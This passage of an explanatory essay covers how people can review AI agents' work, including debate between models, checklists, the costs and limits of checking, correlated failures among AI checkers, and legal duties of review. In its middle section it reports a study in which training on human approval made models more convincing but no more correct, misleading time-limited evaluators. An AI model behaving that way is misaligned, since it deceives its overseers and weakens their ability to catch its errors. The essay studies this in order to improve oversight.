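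Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models with access to a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and could support their arguments with quotations that the software verified. Judges who couldn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Almost any information would have helped these judges, so comparing debate with advice from one model is more informative. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for claims about COVID-19 and found that people's judgements were about 10% more accurate with a debate than with advice from one model. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

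Recchia and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Arguments for both answers helped them when the AI was wrong, but didn't make them more accurate overall. In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

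The results may differ because Khan and colleagues' judges had little to go on besides the debate, while Recchia and colleagues' judges could simply trust an AI that was usually right, which is hard to improve on. A client of a good agent can do the same. If so, debate would be most useful for the few decisions where an error would be very serious.

The battery company could have one model argue for entering the country next year and another argue against. The second model would have a strong reason to look for legal obstacles, while the agent that wrote the report did not. But if the second model also misses the certificate, the judge won't find out about it. Many business questions also have no single right answer for a debate to reveal.

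### Checklists and specialists

A checklist is the easiest aid to provide, but a generic one may add nothing. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had graduate students look for faults in documents that describe what a planned program should do, which are closer to reports than to code. Some students worked as they liked, some used a checklist, and some followed a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault, with different procedures for different members of a team.

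The students with checklists found no more faults than those without. Those with separate procedures found roughly 35% more, and they were no worse at spotting faults their own procedure didn't cover. Meeting to discuss the results didn't increase the total, because the groups dropped about as many real faults as they added. The experiment is old and used students, but it studied how people read, which has changed far less than AI has.

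A checklist item such as "Have you considered regulation?" is easy to tick. The battery company would do better to have one reviewer list every permit a battery importer needs and compare the list with the report. Another could rebuild the revenue forecast from its sources.

Dividing the work among AI specialists helped less in Dong and colleagues' tests. Their judge uses three agents: one lists the video's content and possible errors, one scores its accuracy and coverage, and one plays a student. A single call to the same model had the same average error, 0.55 points. The division still has some uses, because the single call avoided extreme scores and the three agents left notes that a person could inspect. All three agents ran on one model and probably shared its blind spots, whereas a lawyer and an accountant know different things.

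### Better judgement or more confidence

Reviewers will probably need such aids more as agents improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to find and the work may exceed what any one person understands. Dong and colleagues' judge caught the mistake about DNA that all 12 experts had accepted. A model can also critique every report, and a person can often confirm a fault much faster than she could have found it.

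The argument against model-written critiques is that a model can be better at sounding right than at being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on people's approval, then had people with limited time judge the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and on reading questions the evaluators wrongly accepted incorrect answers 24 percentage points more often. A model that writes critiques could learn to do the same if its training rewards critiques that reviewers accept. The redesigned view of an agent's trace had a similar effect, making people more confident in wrong answers.

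Both arguments can be true of the same tool. A critique that quotes the regulation gives the reviewer something to check, but if it only says that the legal section is sound, she has to take it on trust. The company can measure which effect is larger in its own case by planting errors in several old reports and having each reviewer check some with the tool and some without. It should also make some of the AI's critiques wrong on purpose. If reviewers feel surer with the tool but catch no more errors, or if they follow the incorrect critiques, the company should stop using it.

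## What checking costs and when to rely on unchecked work

Most aids that help a reviewer find errors also take her time. If checking the market-entry report takes nearly as long as writing it by hand, the battery company gains little from using an agent. If nobody checks it, the company saves that time but suffers the consequences of any errors that remain. The right amount of checking depends on how often the agent is wrong, how long its errors take to find and how much harm a missed one would do.

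### The limit that review sets

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), OpenAI's comparison of models' work with professionals', reports that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it about 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody reviews the result.

Suppose instead that an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough:

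speedup = expert's time / (model's time + review time + share rejected × expert's time)

GPT-5's work beat the professional's 39% of the time, so the speedup is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), or 1.12. Asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39. With GPT-4o, whose work won only 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster working alone.

Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that these figures depend heavily on the assumption that every failed attempt needs a complete redo. If repairs took no time, the speedup would be 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. The true speedup for GPT-5 therefore lies between 1.1 and 3.6. Even a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't exceed 3.7 unless experts reviewed its work faster or skipped some of it.

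Newer models are closer to this ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. If ties count as good enough and the model writes as fast as GPT-5 did, the formula gives a speedup of 2.3. But GPT-5.5 may well be slower than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as experts, which could mean up to 37 minutes per task. If GPT-5.5 took 37 minutes, its speedup would be about 2.0.

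The review time is also a stand-in, because it comes from graders seeing a task for the first time. A manager who reviews the same kind of report every week would probably be quicker. The calculation leaves out the time companies spend reviewing their own employees' work, which makes the agent look worse than it is.

### Whether checking uses up the gain

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), argues that the effort of checking and correcting AI's work offsets its productivity gains. Wilkins goes further, concluding that AI is "simply much more trouble than it's worth".

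The survey evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. SmarterArticles' *Botsitting* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers by Glean, a company that sells AI software. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. Even if all 6.4 hours have to be subtracted from the 11, more than four are left. But such estimates are unreliable. According to Lijo, software developers in a METR experiment misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

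Whether full review is worthwhile depends mostly on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that it is worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than producing the work, as in copying fields from forms, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. The market-entry report contains both kinds of work, with import duties an example of the first and the recommendation an example of the second. The length of the task matters too. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* estimates that a 72% success rate saves about three hours on a seven-hour task, even when the expert redoes the failures. Much less time can be saved on a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check.

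Skipping the review isn't free either. Lijo calculates how expensive an error can be before a faster but less accurate way of working stops paying:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

In the experiment where consultants worked on a case GPT-4 tended to get wrong, those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245), which is unlikely once a client has acted on the advice.

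### When to stop checking

Feigh also points out that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but not when they have checked enough. Lijo's model gives an answer for simple cases. It needs four numbers:

- the error rate, which is the chance that a draft contains an error that matters
- the average time it takes to find such an error if there is one, say 5 minutes
- the time to repair it, say 10 minutes
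- the cost of an escaped error, say 600 minutes of somebody's work

In the model, checking is a search in which every minute has the same chance of success. A reviewer finds an existing error 63% of the time within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

One more minute of checking costs a minute. If an undetected error remains, that minute has about a one in five chance of finding it, which saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected error remains is above:

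threshold = time to find an error / (cost if it escapes − time to repair it) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%

If the agent's error rate is already below the threshold, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. Otherwise, the best checking time is:

checking time = time to find an error × ln(error rate / threshold)

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
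| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

To be 95% confident that its agent is below the threshold, the company would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A threshold ten times lower would require about ten times as many drafts. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result about whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and sums it up as "better models are harder to audit". It also proves that, without known answers, AI judges and consistency probes can't guarantee a good estimate of how well confidence matches accuracy.

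### Faster work, but not cleaner work

The last column of the table shows that as many errors escape review when an agent is wrong 2% of the time as when it is wrong 20% of the time. This happens because a sensible reviewer stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking, and that point depends on how much harm an error would do and how hard it is to find. A better agent's work starts closer to that point, so the reviewer finishes sooner. Fewer errors escape only once the agent is good enough that nobody needs to check its work.

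Making errors easier to find speeds up checking and lets fewer errors escape. With an error rate of 10%, halving the time it takes to find an error cuts the checking time from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes and the escaped errors from 0.85% to 0.42%. Halving the agent's error rate instead saves about 3.5 minutes and leaves the escaped errors unchanged. A company choosing between a slightly more accurate agent and one that quotes its sources should seriously consider the second, because quotes make errors easier to find.

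This result assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs never introduce new ones, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the agent's true error rate, considers all the harm an escaped error does, including harm to other people, and decides in advance how long to check. If she stops at the first error instead, the escape rate ranges from 0.84% with an agent that is wrong 2% of the time to 0.60% with one that is wrong 30% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better agent. The escape rate also varies with the agent's quality if the chance of finding an error changes during the search. The general idea is more believable than an exactly constant escape rate, and nobody has tested either on people.

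Misjudging how often the agent is wrong wastes a lot of time. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time, but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Her timesheet shows little time spent on review, but the company loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft once it has dealt with the consequences. If she had made the opposite mistake and thought the agent was ten times worse than it was, the loss would have been only 7 minutes, so it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting.

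A reviewer may also check too little because the errors harm somebody else. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore separates the worker's interests from the institution's in a similar model, where the worker decides what to delegate and how carefully to check it.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 / 600).

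In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained a planted error. No wrong figure got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true rate. When he said the rate was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. According to the time values the reviewer had been given, its reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

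The false 3% rate made the reviewer look up lines less often, but whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

At an error rate of 3%, the prices in the instructions imply that a full check isn't worth it. The reviewer mostly followed its instructions, so this isn't evidence that AI reviewers are careless. The problem was the false record, and a company could easily create one by quoting a developer's benchmark score in its reviewer's instructions. The experiment used only one model as reviewer. It also couldn't test whether better agents leave as many escaped errors, because nine lookups cover everything in a brief.

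Another part of the experiment supports the complaint about wasteful review. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. On 20 sets of filings, having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and Sonnet corrected nothing. The 140 clean briefs put Haiku's error rate below about 2.1%. At that error rate and these prices, Lijo could have skipped the review, but he knew this only because he had checked all 140 briefs.

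### Adding checks together

A company can also run several checks on the same report. If each one catches 70% of errors and they miss errors independently, three checks leave 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the errors in the report.

Now suppose that a fifth of all errors are invisible to every check. Each check still catches 70% of errors overall, so it must catch seven eighths of the visible ones. Measured one at a time, the checks look exactly as good as before, but together they do far worse:

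| Number of checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 20% |

In the last column, the third check is almost a waste of money. The company would do better to replace it with a local lawyer who finds half of the previously invisible errors and no others, which would leave 11%.

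Shared errors also make it harder to decide which cases to check. Reviewers often concentrate on those where AI models disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect of this approach when several AI workers vote and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong in about 2% of cases. If something misleads them all in 10% of cases, making each wrong 90% of the time in those cases, the majority is wrong in nearly 12% of all cases and unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time. Checking only the closest votes, about a quarter of all cases, then reduces the overall error rate to 10.0%, while checking the same number at random reduces it to 9.4%. Reviewers should therefore also check some of the claims that every model accepts.

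*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if AI checkers fail in the same way as the agents, adding them can make the share of work that counts as verified look stable while the true reliability falls. AI checkers are tempting to add because they are cheap.

### Who answers for the mistakes

Several professions have rules about reviewing AI's work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises US lawyers that relying on an AI tool's output without appropriate independent review could breach their duty of competence. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is close to Lijo's rule about earning the right to skip checks, though the opinion doesn't set a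 number.

Court filings leave less room for relying on unchecked work. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not market studies. A market-entry report for internal use mostly falls under general duties, such as section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence.

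A duty to review is of little use if the reviewer has no time for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for proper review as a simple inequality:

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewers' available time

If reviewing a deliverable takes 109 minutes, as in GDPval, a reviewer with 30 hours a week can handle 16. If agents produce 50 a week, she has to skip two thirds of them or rush. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. A company that can't review everything properly should therefore decide in advance what to leave unchecked. OpenAI's communications team did this with speaking invitations, letting an agent handle the low-risk requests while people review the others.

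### A summary and a recommendation

Suppose the battery company uses its agent for two jobs. Every week it summarises a trade magazine for the sales team, where an error costs about 30 minutes of confusion and takes 5 minutes to repair. It also recommended entering the new country, where the missing safety certificate could cost $5 million. At $100 an hour, that is equivalent to 3 million minutes of work. These are the results from Lijo's formulas if each job has a 10% chance of such an error:

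| | Weekly summary | Market-entry recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | 20% | 0.004% |
| Clean checks needed to justify stopping | 14 | About 75,000 |
| Best checking time | None | About 16 hours |

The company can stop checking the summaries after about three months without an error. It will never collect the 75,000 market-entry reports it would need to justify skipping their review, and 14 perfect summaries are no evidence that the agent knows product law. But reviewing a report takes 16 hours, while a consultant might need weeks to write one, so the agent can still save time even with heavy review.

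The company can reduce the stakes by making the decision reversible. If it files a $20,000 import application before it commits the rest of the money, the missing certificate would probably cost it $20,000 instead of $5 million, and the best checking time falls to less than five hours. This works only for errors that the application reveals, and it would not reveal an exaggerated sales forecast.

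An agent that asks before important steps may also help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model carries on with reasonable assumptions if the user doesn't reply to a question, but waits for an answer if the decision has serious consequences. It can wait only if it recognises that a decision is serious, and the agent that wrote the market-entry report evidently didn't recognise this about the certificate.

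The 16-hour figure also holds only if the reviewer would eventually find the error. So the company should give some of those hours to someone who knows product regulation, and decide beforehand who can stop the launch.
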